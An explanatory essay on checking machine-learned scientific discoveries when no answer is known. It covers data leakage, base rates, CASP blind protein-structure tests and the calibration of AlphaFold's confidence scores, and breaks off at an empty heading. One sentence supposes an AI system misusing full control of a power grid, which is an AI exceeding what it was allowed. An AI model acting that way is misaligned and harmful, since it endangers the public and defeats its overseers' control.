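# How scientists check machine-learned discoveries when no answer is known, and what carries over to AI research agents

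## What it means for a discovery to have no known answer

Machine learning builds computer programs, called models, by fitting them to examples instead of writing out rules. A model fitted to thousands of labelled X-rays can label a new one. For much of the field's history, the labels were things people already knew or could easily check, such as whether a photograph showed a cat. Scientists now also use models to propose things nobody knows, such as the folded shape of a protein, a crystal that ought to be stable, or a formula underlying a set of measurements. The correct answer that such a proposal could be checked against is usually called the ground truth. A discovery is, almost by definition, a claim made before the ground truth is available, so scientists have had to find other reasons to believe or disbelieve it.

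### How a model gets its mark

Researchers start with cases whose answers they know and split them at random into two parts. They use the larger part, the training data, to fit the model, which means the program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match the recorded answers. Then they run the finished model on the remaining cases and count its mistakes. This is a held-out test, and the share of cases the model gets wrong is its error rate. When data are scarce, researchers often split the cases into, say, five parts and hold out each part in turn, which is called cross-validation. They hold data out because a flexible model can memorise its training answers, which doesn't help it predict new cases.

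A good score on this test is evidence that the model will do well on more cases from the same pool, but discoveries tend to lie outside that pool. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) cites pneumonia detectors that worked on images from one hospital but failed on images from another, because the two hospitals produced their images slightly differently. It also cites an autism diagnosis study that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

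A model can also score well on a test that doesn't measure what scientists need to know. In *A critical examination of compound stability predictions from machine-learned formation energies*, Bartel, Trewartha and colleagues (2020) tested seven models that predict a compound's formation energy, the energy it releases or absorbs when it forms from its elements. Most models' predictions differed from the standard physics calculation by about as much as that calculation differs from experiment. But a compound's stability depends on how its energy compares with that of competing compounds, and those differences are typically ten to a hundred times smaller than formation energies. Of the six models that used only the chemical formula, five sorted stable from unstable compounds correctly 58 to 65% of the time, while labeling every compound unstable would have been correct 60% of the time.

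### Leakage

The held-out test also assumes that the model has not already seen the held-out answers. Leakage is any route by which the answer, or something close to it, reaches the model before the test. Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types in three groups. The first group is failures to separate training data from test data: there is no test set, the same record appears in both sets, or the researchers chose which variables to use after looking at all the data, including the test set. In the second group, the model has an input it should not have. One study, for example, predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it. In the third group, the test set does not match the claim, for instance because it contains the same patients as the training set when the claim is about new patients. Kapoor and Narayanan also include biased sampling here, which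 earlier writers had not counted as leakage.

Kapoor and Narayanan gathered 22 earlier reviews from 17 fields, which together identified 294 papers affected by leakage. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields when they last updated its table in May 2024. These counts of known cases can't be turned into a rate for science as a whole, because the survey started from reviews that had reported errors. Leakage removes the evidence for a claim but doesn't prove the claim false. Kapoor and Narayanan looked most closely at the prediction of civil wars, where several papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex models far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. That advantage disappeared once the leaks were fixed.

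Later work has measured how much different leaks matter. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, ran leaky and clean versions of the same analysis on 2,047 datasets and compared their AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). Rescaling the variables with the test data included, which textbooks commonly warn against, changed the AUC by at most 0.005. Trying several model configurations and keeping whichever scored best on the test data added 0.040 on average, and keeping the best of ten random starting points added 0.045. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, likewise found in a much smaller benchmark that leaks involving the test labels or duplicate records inflate scores and that simple rescaling hardly does. Filling gaps in the data with medians taken over the whole set was also harmless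 on average in that benchmark, but it is not always safe. The result of one of the civil-war papers did not hold up because gaps in the training and test data had been filled together.

Both benchmarks mostly use tables whose rows are independent, and leakage can do far more damage when rows are related. Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, screened 95 papers on diagnosing schizophrenia from EEG, the electrical activity recorded at the scalp. Of 119 evaluations, 74 leaked, 25 did not, and 20 were not described well enough to tell. The median best accuracy was 97% in the leaky group and 86% in the clean one. That gap alone proves little because the papers used different methods, but Racz and Csukly also ran leaky and clean evaluations themselves. The usual mistake is to cut each person's recording into short pieces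 and spread them across the training and test sets, which lets a model score well by recognising the person. On one dataset of 28 people, an ensemble of decision trees scored 97.5% this way and 64.7% when each person's pieces stayed together. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis*, a review of 44 studies, describes a brain-scan dataset on which accuracy fell from 94% to 66% when the researchers split by patient instead of by image slice.

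Pooling studies does not remove the bias from data leakage. In *Data leakage in machine learning studies creep into meta-analytic estimates*, van de Mortel and van Wingen (2025) re-examined a published meta-analysis on predicting whether treatment for depression will work. At least 20 of its brain-scan studies (45%) showed signs of leakage. Without these studies, brain scans still predicted better than clinical data, but by a smaller and much less certain margin.

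### When true discoveries are rare

Even if no data leaked and the new cases resemble the old ones, most of a model's claims can still be false because true discoveries are rare.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidates (1%) are real, and a method flags 80% of the real ones and 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not real | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
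| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

The method makes 575 claims and 80 are true, about 14%. That share is its positive predictive value. If π is the fraction of candidates that are real, s the fraction of real ones the method catches and f the fraction of the others it wrongly flags, then

positive predictive value = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

and here that is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.0495), or 0.139. The ordinary error rate gives no hint of trouble. The method is wrong on 515 candidates in 10,000, so it is about 95% accurate. A "method" that never flags anything would be 99% accurate and would discover nothing.

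A flag multiplies the odds that a candidate is real by s/f, which is 16 in this example, so odds of 1 to 99 become 16 to 99, or 14%. If π had been 40% instead of 1%, the same method would have been right in 91% of its claims. A share of 40% is realistic for a test set, since roughly that share of compounds is stable in the database that Bartel and colleagues used, which consists largely of known materials. They put the share among all conceivable materials several orders of magnitude lower. To imitate a real search, they had their formula-only models screen 13,659 possible lithium-manganese oxides, of which the database listed 9 as stable. Each model flagged between 507 and 685 compounds, including one or two of the nine. Some of the other flagged compounds might be stable too, but Bartel and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that such a well-studied family contained hundreds of undiscovered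 stable compounds.

Models have improved a lot since then. In *Matbench Discovery*, Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2023) set up a standing test of 215,488 candidate crystals, of which 32,942, about 15%, count as stable according to the physics calculation. Matbench Discovery's *Crystal Stability Prediction Metrics* list a 2023 model, MACE-MP-0, that catches 80% of the stable crystals and wrongly flags 11% of the others, so 58% of its claims are true. A 2025 model, eSEN-30M-OAM, catches 92% and wrongly flags 1.3%, so 93% of its claims are true. The top-ranked model on the Matbench Discovery leaderboard in November 2026 is also at 93%. But if only 1% of candidates were stable, the formula would give a positive predictive value of about 42% with eSEN's error rates. If one in a thousand were stable, it would be about 7%. These last two figures are calculated rather than measured, and they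 generously assume that the error rates would hold for more unusual chemistry.

The best-known use of the formula is in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005). Ioannidis applied reasoning from medical diagnosis to whole fields of research, added terms for bias and for many teams pursuing the same result, and concluded that in most settings a published claim is more likely false than true. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* reports that critics have called his assumptions pessimistic. The model is also crude because it treats every hypothesis as either true or false. The arithmetic is sound, but its result depends on π, which nobody knows in a real search.

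Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) showed in *Most Published Research Findings Are False* that repeating the test helps a great deal in Ioannidis's model. If the 575 flagged candidates go through a second test with the same error rates, about 64 true and 25 false claims survive, so 72% of the survivors are true. The second test's errors must be independent of the first's. If a quirk of the data caused an error the first time, rerunning the method on the same data will reproduce it.

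### Four ways of lacking the answer

How anyone can check a claim depends on why the answer is missing.

Sometimes the answer exists but is withheld. An experimenter has made a measurement but not published it, or the organisers of a contest keep the test set private. In CASP, the contest for predicting protein structures, entrants predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet released. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that this is unusual, because in most research that relies on machine learning, the person building the model can see the whole dataset throughout, and much leakage starts with that access.

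More often nobody has the answer yet, but researchers can get it with enough computing or laboratory work. For example, they can check whether a predicted crystal is stable. A physics calculation gives a first answer, though such calculations have taken up to 45% of the computing time on one British national supercomputer. Making the material, as the robotic A-Lab tries to do, takes more resources but gives stronger evidence. When checking is possible, a low positive predictive value means more checking, but it need not discredit the method. At 14%, a laboratory makes about seven attempts per real find, compared with a hundred if it picked candidates at random. The low value becomes a problem when someone publishes the 575 claims without testing them.

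A search may also have nothing to find. About a decade ago, both large experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, recorded a small excess of events at an energy of around 750 GeV, a possible sign of a new particle. Symmetry's *Six questions physicists ask when evaluating scientific claims* recounts that theorists wrote some 500 papers about it. The excess disappeared when the experiments quadrupled their data. Physicists had no known answer to check the result against, and a search that finds nothing can only limit how strong any remaining signal could be.

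Many machine-learning methods return a result even when there is nothing to find. The statistician Genevera Allen, then at Rice University, made this point at a scientific meeting in Washington in February 2019, and Science News' *Why a data scientist warns against always trusting AI’s scientific discoveries* (2019) reported her example of a clustering algorithm, which sorts data into groups. If asked for three groups of patients it returns three, and if asked for four it returns four, whether or not the patients fall into groups at all. Headlines about a machine-learning "crisis" followed, and so did a rebuttal, American Scientist's *People Cause Replication Problems, Not Machine Learning* (2019). Allen herself claimed less than the headlines did, saying in Rice News' *Q&A with Genevera Allen* (2019) that she had no figures and that the extent of the problem was unknown. Kapoor and Narayanan's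 survey later supplied figures for leakage, which is a different fault. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery*, Allen, Gan and Zheng (2023) explain why a held-out test does not simply solve the problem Allen raised. Many methods describe only the data they were given and provide no rule for new data, and there is no agreed score for how accurate a grouping is.

Finally, some questions have answers that nobody can safely or practically observe. Whether an AI system would misuse full control of a power grid is a factual question, but giving it that control to find out would be too dangerous. In other cases the obstacle is practical. Researchers often use a fitted model to rank its inputs by importance, hoping to learn which genes drive a disease, for example, but the true ranking is almost never available for comparison. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (Gan, Zikry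 and Allen, 2025) therefore tested something weaker, whether the ranking stays the same when the model is trained on a different random part of the data. The rankings often changed. They were less stable than the models' predictions, and more accurate models did not give more stable rankings. An unstable ranking is a poor basis for a discovery, but even a stable one may be wrong, because, as Allen and colleagues had noted, two methods can each return the same ranking every time and still contradict each other.

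## Blind prediction: protein structures with sealed answers

When someone else has the answer but hasn't published it, scientists can test a model with a blind prediction, which is stricter than a held-out test. Because the answer isn't public, it can't have leaked into the training data. The predictor submits the prediction before the answer is released and can't change it afterwards. An independent assessor then scores it, so the predictor can't pick a flattering measure or leave out failures. A held-out test usually guarantees none of this, because the model's builders hold the answers and do the scoring themselves.

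Feedback can spoil a blind test even if the answers stay hidden. In June 2025 the Arc Institute, a biology research institute, launched the Virtual Cell Challenge, in which teams predict how human embryonic cells react when researchers silence a gene. According to Chen in *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs*, the organisers used 150 genes for training and 50 for a live leaderboard, and kept back 100 for the final ranking. If a team submits to a leaderboard repeatedly and keeps whatever raises its score, part of that score will eventually come from trial and error. Teams can't tune their predictions this way to the last 100 genes, because they get no feedback on them.

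### A round of CASP

The Arc Institute's team took its inspiration from CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which has run every two years since 1994. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can read the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, quickly and cheaply, but working out the shape by experiment can take years. CASP's entrants get the sequence and have to predict the shape.

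At the start of each CASP round, the organisers, Moult, Fidelis and colleagues, look for prediction targets by asking laboratories for protein structures that they have just solved or are about to solve. A laboratory can offer one through a web form, by email, or by ticking a box when it deposits the structure in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of such structures. The organisers ask depositors who tick the box to keep the entry on hold for eight weeks. The Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17 call for targets* forbids revealing the structure in a paper, preprint or conference talk until the predictions are in. In return, the experimenters can co-author a paper in the journal issue that follows each round. The organisers obtained 1,300 targets this way in the first sixteen rounds.

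The organisers then post the sequences. According to the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17* (2026), they planned to release the first targets of the 2026 round in the last week of April, and they closed the season on 11 September. Some entrants are servers, programs that answer without human help, typically within three days. A group can submit several models of one target but must mark one as its first choice. A laboratory that wants to enter as more than one group must show that its methods differ, and the Center may disqualify the extra groups if they don't. Otherwise a laboratory could enter ten near-copies of one method and advertise the one that happened to score best, much like the best-of-ten selection that inflated scores in Roth's leakage benchmark.

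Outside experts assess the predictions. The Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP16* lists them by name for the 2024 round, bars them from entering the parts they assess, and tells entrants not to contact them. The assessors may add new measures of accuracy, so the scoring isn't entirely fixed in advance. Where possible they also apply the old measures, so readers can see how much changing the measures affects the results.

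The best-known measure is GDT_TS, or GDT for short. It compares the positions of the α-carbons, one central atom per amino acid, in the predicted and the experimental structure. The assessors' software lays one structure over the other and counts what percentage of these atoms fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions, looking for the best overlay at each distance. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and two bonded carbon atoms sit about 1.5 apart.) GDT is the average of the four percentages:

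GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Suppose a prediction for a protein of 200 amino acids is checked using one atom from each, and 120 of those atoms are within 1 ångström of their real positions, 160 within 2, 184 within 4 and 196 within 8. The percentages are 60, 80, 92 and 98, and the GDT is their average, 82.5. A perfect match scores 100, and Chen describes predictions scoring in the 20s and 30s as nothing like the real structure.

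A small part of a model can be badly wrong and barely lower its GDT. Suppose 196 of the 200 atoms are off by 0.9 ångströms and a loose tail of four is off by 30. The GDT is 98. The root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), an older measure that squares each error before averaging, is about 4 ångströms, which looks poor. Errors at hinges can lower GDT much more. If a protein has two equal halves and a model gets each half right but the angle between them wrong, no overlay fits both, and the score can drop to around 50. Assessors therefore sometimes split a protein and score the pieces separately. GDT also leaves out the side chains, the parts of each amino acid that stick out from the backbone, which matter a great deal to a chemist designing a drug.

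### AlphaFold 2 in 2020

For most of CASP's history, entrants mostly failed. Chen puts typical scores before 2020 between the 30s and the 50s. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, told Chen that the field would have stuck for years with some ideas it was excited about if blind tests hadn't shown them to be "duds". In the 2018 round, entrants got the overall fold of most proteins right for the first time.

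In 2020, Google DeepMind entered CASP14 with AlphaFold 2, a neural network trained on the Protein Data Bank. It regularly scored in the 90s, even on the hardest class of proteins. Moult called the result "so close to the experimental limit, that it was just astonishing". *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model for each target in that round had a median GDT above 90 and an average just below 90. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, AlphaFold 2 was as accurate as experiment on 70 of nearly 100 targets.

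At CASP, DeepMind didn't choose the target proteins and couldn't have seen their structures, and the other groups worked from the same sequences. Ordinary leakage therefore couldn't explain the gap between AlphaFold 2 and the rest. Structural biologists would have had reason to dismiss equally high scores on proteins DeepMind had chosen itself. The work on AlphaFold 2 later led to a Nobel Prize.

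### The 2024 round

By CASP16, in 2024, most successful entrants were using some version of AlphaFold. Kryshtafovych and colleagues count 110 research groups, 200 methods and 101 targets in that round. The results varied greatly by type of molecule.

Predictions were most accurate for single proteins. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that at least one entrant found the correct fold for every target. Scores had barely changed since 2022, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues think that's because most predictions are already as close to the experimental structure as experimental uncertainty allows. The assessor for cryo-electron microscopy, a technique that images frozen molecules, used the predictions to suggest corrections to three of the experimental structures. So the reference structures have errors too, and once predictions get this close to them, CASP can do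 little to distinguish a better method from a slightly worse one. The problem isn't completely solved, though. Of the 54 proteins or pieces of proteins that the assessors marked, 21 had no model that scored 90 or more, and all but three of those came from proteins at least 500 amino acids long. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, add that local details, irregular regions and the effects of mutations remain hard to model.

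Complexes, in which several chains fit together, were much harder. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, more than 30% of these targets were very challenging, and each group got only about a quarter of those right. Many involved an antibody attached to its antigen, the molecule it binds. The partners in an ordinary complex have often evolved together, so matching changes across species give hints about which parts touch, but an antibody and its antigen have no such shared history.

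One group, kozakovvajda, did far better than the others on antibodies, with a success rate above 60%. Kryshtafovych and colleagues mention eight antibody targets and poor scores on three, so the rate seems to come from about five successes. A standard 95% confidence interval for five out of eight runs from 31% to 86%. A blind test can also show that a method works without showing which parts of it were responsible, and that is unclear here. The assessment of complexes says that the group did not use AlphaFold as its main framework, and suggests that other approaches may be promising. Kryshtafovych and colleagues describe a mixture of physics-based docking, heavy sampling and several versions of AlphaFold, and they can't say how much the physics contributed.

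RNA is chemically similar to DNA and, like proteins, it folds. CASP's results on 42 RNA targets contradicted claims that deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks like AlphaFold, had already solved RNA structure prediction. When no related structure was available, almost every prediction was poor, and the best deep-learning entries were no better than traditional methods. On one target, the closest model reproduced nearly all the standard base pairs, the kind that hold DNA together, but none of the six unusual pairs found by experiment.

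The results for ligands, small molecules such as drugs that bind to a protein, look better, at least by the field's usual standard. The drug companies Roche and Idorsia supplied 228 complexes, and AlphaFold 3, the 2024 successor, placed the molecule with a median error just above 1 ångström. Researchers in the field count anything under 2.5 as a success, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues doubt that a chemist choosing the next compound to make would accept more than about 1. AlphaFold 3 met that stricter standard about half the time. Predictions of how strongly each molecule binds were poor. The rankings reached a Kendall's tau of 0.42, which, if there are no ties, means about 71% of pairs were in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. Giving entrants the experimental structures didn't help.

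### The 2026 round and what a round costs

The organisers of CASP17 responded by looking for targets on which current methods fail. They asked for immune complexes, large assemblies, RNA without known relatives and proteins with little evolutionary information. Their rule of thumb was that a structure AlphaFold 3 can already model well probably isn't worth including. They also released protein targets in two stages. Entrants first made predictions without knowing the stoichiometry (how many copies of each chain a complex contains), then the organisers supplied it and asked for new models. Before 2024 they had always supplied it at the start, which made the test easier than ordinary research, where researchers may not know it. The Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17 in numbers* (2026) listed 269 registered groups partway through the season.

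The first reported results are rankings, published in a story for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026). It reports that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places at the closing conference in Rome, including for single proteins, stoichiometry and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction engines side by side and then selects among their models. The story gives no accuracy scores, so the first place for immune complexes could mean either that antibodies have become tractable or that the other teams did worse.

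Even with scores, rounds are hard to compare because each one has new targets. Scores for complexes rose a little between 2022 and 2024, but the assessors thought the 2024 targets might have been slightly easier. The 2026 targets are chosen because AlphaFold 3 struggles with them, which makes them harder and also puts AlphaFold 3 at a disadvantage. A rival that was no better overall but made different mistakes would beat it on those targets.

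Blind tests also cost money. CASP ran into a funding crisis in 2025, when its grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ended. The grant record, NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, shows an award of $638,990 for fiscal year 2024 and an end date of 31 May 2025. CASP17 went ahead the following spring, and its website lists an NIH institute as a sponsor. If a two-year round takes two awards of that size, it costs about $1.3 million, or about $13,000 for each of the 101 targets in 2024. This excludes the most expensive part, the laboratory work that produced the answers. CASP gets those answers free because experimenters wanted the structures anyway, but a field without a steady supply of them would have to pay for that work too. Holding out part of an existing dataset costs almost nothing, which is one reason it is much more common than blind testing.

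### Relatives in the training data

Keeping a structure secret guarantees that no model has trained on it, but a model may still have trained on a very similar one. Proteins come in families, and the Protein Data Bank may already contain a close relative of a CASP target, or the same protein bound to a different molecule. Structural biologists use the word "template" for a known structure that can guide a prediction. A program can look up templates while making a prediction, or it can have learned from them during training, which is much harder to detect.

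Accuracy was very poor on the RNA targets without templates. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suspect the main cause is a shortage of RNA structures to learn from, since the Protein Data Bank released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024. RNA may also be a harder problem. The ligand results need the same caution, because all 228 complexes involved well-known drug targets, and fragments resembling many of the compounds were already in the archive. CASP16 had only one ligand target of a really new kind. One group got it right, which is encouraging but only one case. Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite a separate benchmark in which the accuracy of such methods fell dramatically on novel complexes.

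Proteins that switch between several shapes are the most contested case. Some researchers suspect that AlphaFold-type models predict an alternative shape only if it was in their training data. CASP16 had ten targets with distinct alternative shapes, and the assessors called five of them partial successes. Only one of the five yielded accurate predictions of a previously unknown shape, and all five had partial templates. The assessors couldn't tell whether the best predictions used those templates, so the results fit the suspicion but can't confirm it.

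A more direct approach is to take the known structures away. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well coding agents (AI systems that write and run their own programs) could predict protein structures within a fixed time. The agents did reasonably well when they could search databases of sequences and structures, and much worse when they couldn't. This shows that the agents depend on the databases, but not which kind of database matters more or whether AlphaFold would also do worse without them.

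Whether any of this counts against a method depends on the claim being made for it. A biologist whose protein has fifty known relatives wants the program to use them, and a CASP score on similar targets is a fair guide to how well it will do. The same score would be weak evidence that the program has learned the physics of folding, or that it will work on an unfamiliar molecule. Kapoor and Narayanan would call this a mismatch between the test set and the claim. Reporting results separately for targets with and without relatives solves much of the problem, and CASP17's call for unrelated targets should make that easier.

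### From an average to one protein

Even apart from templates, CASP's targets are a non-random sample of proteins, because they depend on which structures laboratories solved that year and were willing to keep secret. Membrane proteins, which sit in the cell's outer layer and include many drug targets, made up only 15 of the marked units across three rounds. Predictions for them looked as accurate as for other proteins, but 15 cases are too few to rule out a modest difference. Proteins with few known evolutionary relatives were so rare in 2024 that the assessors couldn't tell whether having few relatives hurts accuracy. Many stretches of protein never settle into one shape, so they have no single structure for an experimenter to solve or for CASP to mark.

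A median can also hide the failures that matter to a user. In 2024 AlphaFold 3 and ColabFold, a public server that runs AlphaFold 2, had the same median score on single proteins, but AlphaFold 2 scored more than ten points lower on seven targets. For the ligands, AlphaFold 3's median error was just over 1 ångström, while its mean error was nearly 2 because a minority of predictions were badly wrong.

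Some of the most impressive charts from CASP show the best model for each target from any group. For nearly every ligand target in 2024, at least one group submitted an accurate answer, but most individual methods also produced many bad ones. The assessors could identify the good answers because they had the experimental structures for comparison. Before the experiment, nobody knows which group to believe, and groups often can't pick the best of their own attempts. The assessors of both single proteins and complexes called this a persistent weakness, and two leading groups on complexes had a smaller lead when only first choices counted. Zheng and colleagues' coding agents were barely better than chance at picking the best of their own attempts. A researcher with one protein and no experimental structure therefore needs some indication of whether the prediction for that protein is good, and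 AlphaFold attaches confidence scores to its structures for that purpose.

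## Calibrated confidence: when to trust a single prediction

Forecasters are calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which they announce a 70% chance of rain. The same definition works for a program that attaches a confidence to each of its claims. For every level of confidence p, a share p of the claims made at that level should be true:

P(claim is true | stated confidence = p) = p

To measure calibration, researchers group a program's predictions by stated confidence and count how many in each group were right. They can only do this with predictions whose answers they already know. The three invented programs below each make 200 predictions.

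| Program | Stated confidence | Predictions | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| A | 50% | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| B | 99% | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| B | 80% | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| C | 70% | 200 | 140 | 70% |

All three are right 140 times out of 200, an accuracy of 70%. A and C are perfectly calibrated, while B is overconfident by 19 points in one group and 20 in the other. But C doesn't help readers decide which predictions to believe, because it gives them all the same confidence. B's numbers still separate better predictions from worse ones, and anyone who had seen the table could correct them.

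A model can also be calibrated over a whole group of cases but not over a smaller group within it. Suppose 80 of A's 100 most confident predictions were about familiar proteins and all were right, while 20 were about unfamiliar ones and only 10 were right. A would still be calibrated overall, with 90 of the 100 right, but a biologist with an unfamiliar protein should put the chance that A's prediction is right at 50%, not 90%.

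### AlphaFold's two confidence scores

AlphaFold gives every residue (one amino acid in the chain) a score from 0 to 100 called pLDDT, the predicted local distance difference test. Calculating the actual LDDT requires an experimental structure. As *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* explains, LDDT uses pairs of atoms that are near each other in the experimental structure and measures the percentage of their distances that the prediction reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. The score is the average of the four percentages, so a residue with 70, 85, 95 and 98% gets 87. LDDT doesn't require laying one structure over the other, so a wrong angle between two halves of a protein barely changes it, though the same error can greatly lower a GDT score.

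During training, AlphaFold 2 predicts proteins whose structures are known, so software can calculate the real LDDT of every residue. A small extra network learns to predict that number from the main network's internal values. Its prediction, the pLDDT, is available even for a new protein, whose real LDDT can't be calculated. AlphaFold 3 builds a structure by removing noise from random atom positions over many steps, but training covers only one step at a time, so it produced no finished structure to score. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes running a quick version of the whole process during training and using its errors to teach the confidence network.

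A pLDDT of 90 is therefore a forecast that the residue will score 90 on LDDT, not a 90% chance that the residue is right. The forecast is calibrated if residues with a pLDDT of 90 score 90 on average. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, checked this on 10,795 protein chains newer than the training data. The best-fitting line was LDDT = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17, so chains with a pLDDT of 90 scored about 88.6 on average, which is very good calibration. The correlation was 0.76, so pLDDT accounted for a little over half of the variation in real accuracy, and individual chains could still score much higher or lower than their forecast.

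Biologists mostly read the score in bands. Varadi, Anyango and colleagues (2021), in *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, call 90 and above very high confidence, 70 to 90 confident, 50 to 70 low and anything under 50 very low. Above 70, the backbone is generally correct. Above 90, the side chains usually point the right way too, with the first angle correct about 80% of the time. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* that when DeepMind ran AlphaFold on nearly every human protein, 58% of all residues scored above 70 and 36% scored above 90.

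Because pLDDT is local, a predicted structure can have high scores throughout and still have its parts in the wrong arrangement. AlphaFold also outputs a predicted aligned error, which estimates, for each pair of residues x and y, how many ångströms out of place x would be if someone lined up the predicted and real structures at y. Suppose a protein has two compact parts, called domains, each with a pLDDT of 95. If the predicted aligned error between them is 3 ångströms, a biologist can take their relative position seriously. If it is 25, the prediction shows two good domains in an arbitrary arrangement, and Varadi and colleagues tell users to attach no biological meaning to that arrangement.

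Laboratories also use these scores when solving structures by experiment. X-ray crystallographers often need a rough model of their protein before they can interpret their data. *AlphaFold two years on* reports that AlphaFold predictions worked as that model in 208 of 215 recent cases, in most of which older starting models had probably failed. The software can remove the low-confidence parts of a prediction or give them less weight. In *Alishewanella Phage LSH1 from the Sea Surface Microlayer*, a group studying a virus that infects bacteria reran some predictions with a deliberately wrong number of protein copies to see whether the confidence scores alone would have identified the right number.

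### Checking high-confidence residues against raw data

Structures deposited in the Protein Data Bank are interpretations of raw data and can be wrong, so some researchers had suggested that AlphaFold might be right where it disagreed with a deposited structure. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, tested this using electron density maps, which show where the electrons in a crystal are. They took the 102 best maps from the same set of 215 structures. They had computed these maps starting from AlphaFold predictions and without using the deposited structures, so any bias would favour AlphaFold.

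The deposited structures fitted the maps much better, with an average correlation of 0.86, against 0.56 for AlphaFold's predictions. Terwilliger and colleagues then measured how far each α-carbon in the predictions lay from its deposited position. For comparison, they took the same measurement between pairs of experimental structures of the same protein in two different crystal forms, which differ a little because proteins flex and pack differently.

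| | Median distance (Å) | Share more than 2 Å away |
|---|---|---|
| pLDDT above 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| pLDDT 80 to 90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| pLDDT 70 to 80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| pLDDT below 70 | 3.5 | 77% |
| Same protein, two crystal forms | 0.3 | 5% |

So confidence tracks error, but one in ten of the most confident residues was more than 2 ångströms off, twice the rate between two crystals of the same protein. This is consistent with the good calibration that Jumper and colleagues found, because the distances come from overlaying whole chains and so include bending and shifted domains, which pLDDT isn't meant to detect. When Terwilliger and colleagues used software to remove smooth distortions, the typical deviation of a whole prediction fell from 1.0 to 0.4 ångströms, the same as for the pairs of crystals.

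The researchers moved each predicted side chain onto the experimental backbone before comparing it, so distortion can't explain the errors in side chains. Among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20% of side chains differed clearly from the deposited structure and 7% were clearly incompatible with the map. The figures for pairs of crystals were 6% and 2%. Residues that the original papers had singled out for discussion, often because they matter to the protein's function, were incompatible just as often (53 of 733, or 7%). At that rate, a chemist fitting a drug into a pocket lined by a dozen side chains should expect about one to be wrong.

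In the sample, 86% of residues had a pLDDT above 90, compared with 36% across human proteins. The sample was therefore easy in this respect, and the figures for the lower bands come from few residues.

### Confidence in complexes

CASP's 2024 round tested confidence scores as well as structures. For single proteins, *Model Quality Assessment for CASP16* (Fadini, Studer and Read, 2025) compared predicted and real LDDT for 54 groups on 93 proteins or parts of proteins. The best results all came from groups that scored every atom instead of every residue, and the top groups had all used AlphaFold 3. One group seemed to improve on AlphaFold 3's own scores, but its lead disappeared when the assessors removed three of the 93 targets.

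In complexes, it matters most that the surfaces where chains touch are right. Accuracy estimates for the residues on these surfaces improved a lot between 2022 and 2024. On one measure of contacts between chains, the average correlation between estimated and real accuracy for leading groups rose from 0.41 to 0.76, though the targets were different. The four best methods judged each model by how well it agreed with models from other groups. Their scores are less useful outside the contest because an ordinary user rarely has many independent models of the same complex (Fadini, Adiyaman and colleagues, 2025, *Highlights of model quality assessment in CASP16*). AlphaFold 3's own pLDDT did nearly as well, but it was weaker on measures specific to contacts between chains. *Benchmarking of AlphaFold2 accuracy self-estimates as indicators of empirical model quality* found that AlphaFold 2's pLDDT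 was reliable for single chains but rated some poor models of complexes too highly.

The round's organisers also tested how well groups could pick out the best models, giving them up to 8,040 AlphaFold 2 models of each target and asking for the best five. Even the best pick by any group ranked, on average, only 62nd or 147th in its pool, depending on the measure. These ranks overstate the difficulty, since some pools contained hundreds of nearly identical models. For complexes of different proteins, though, selecting models by AlphaFold 2's built-in scores worked better than any outside method.

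### Where the scores mislead

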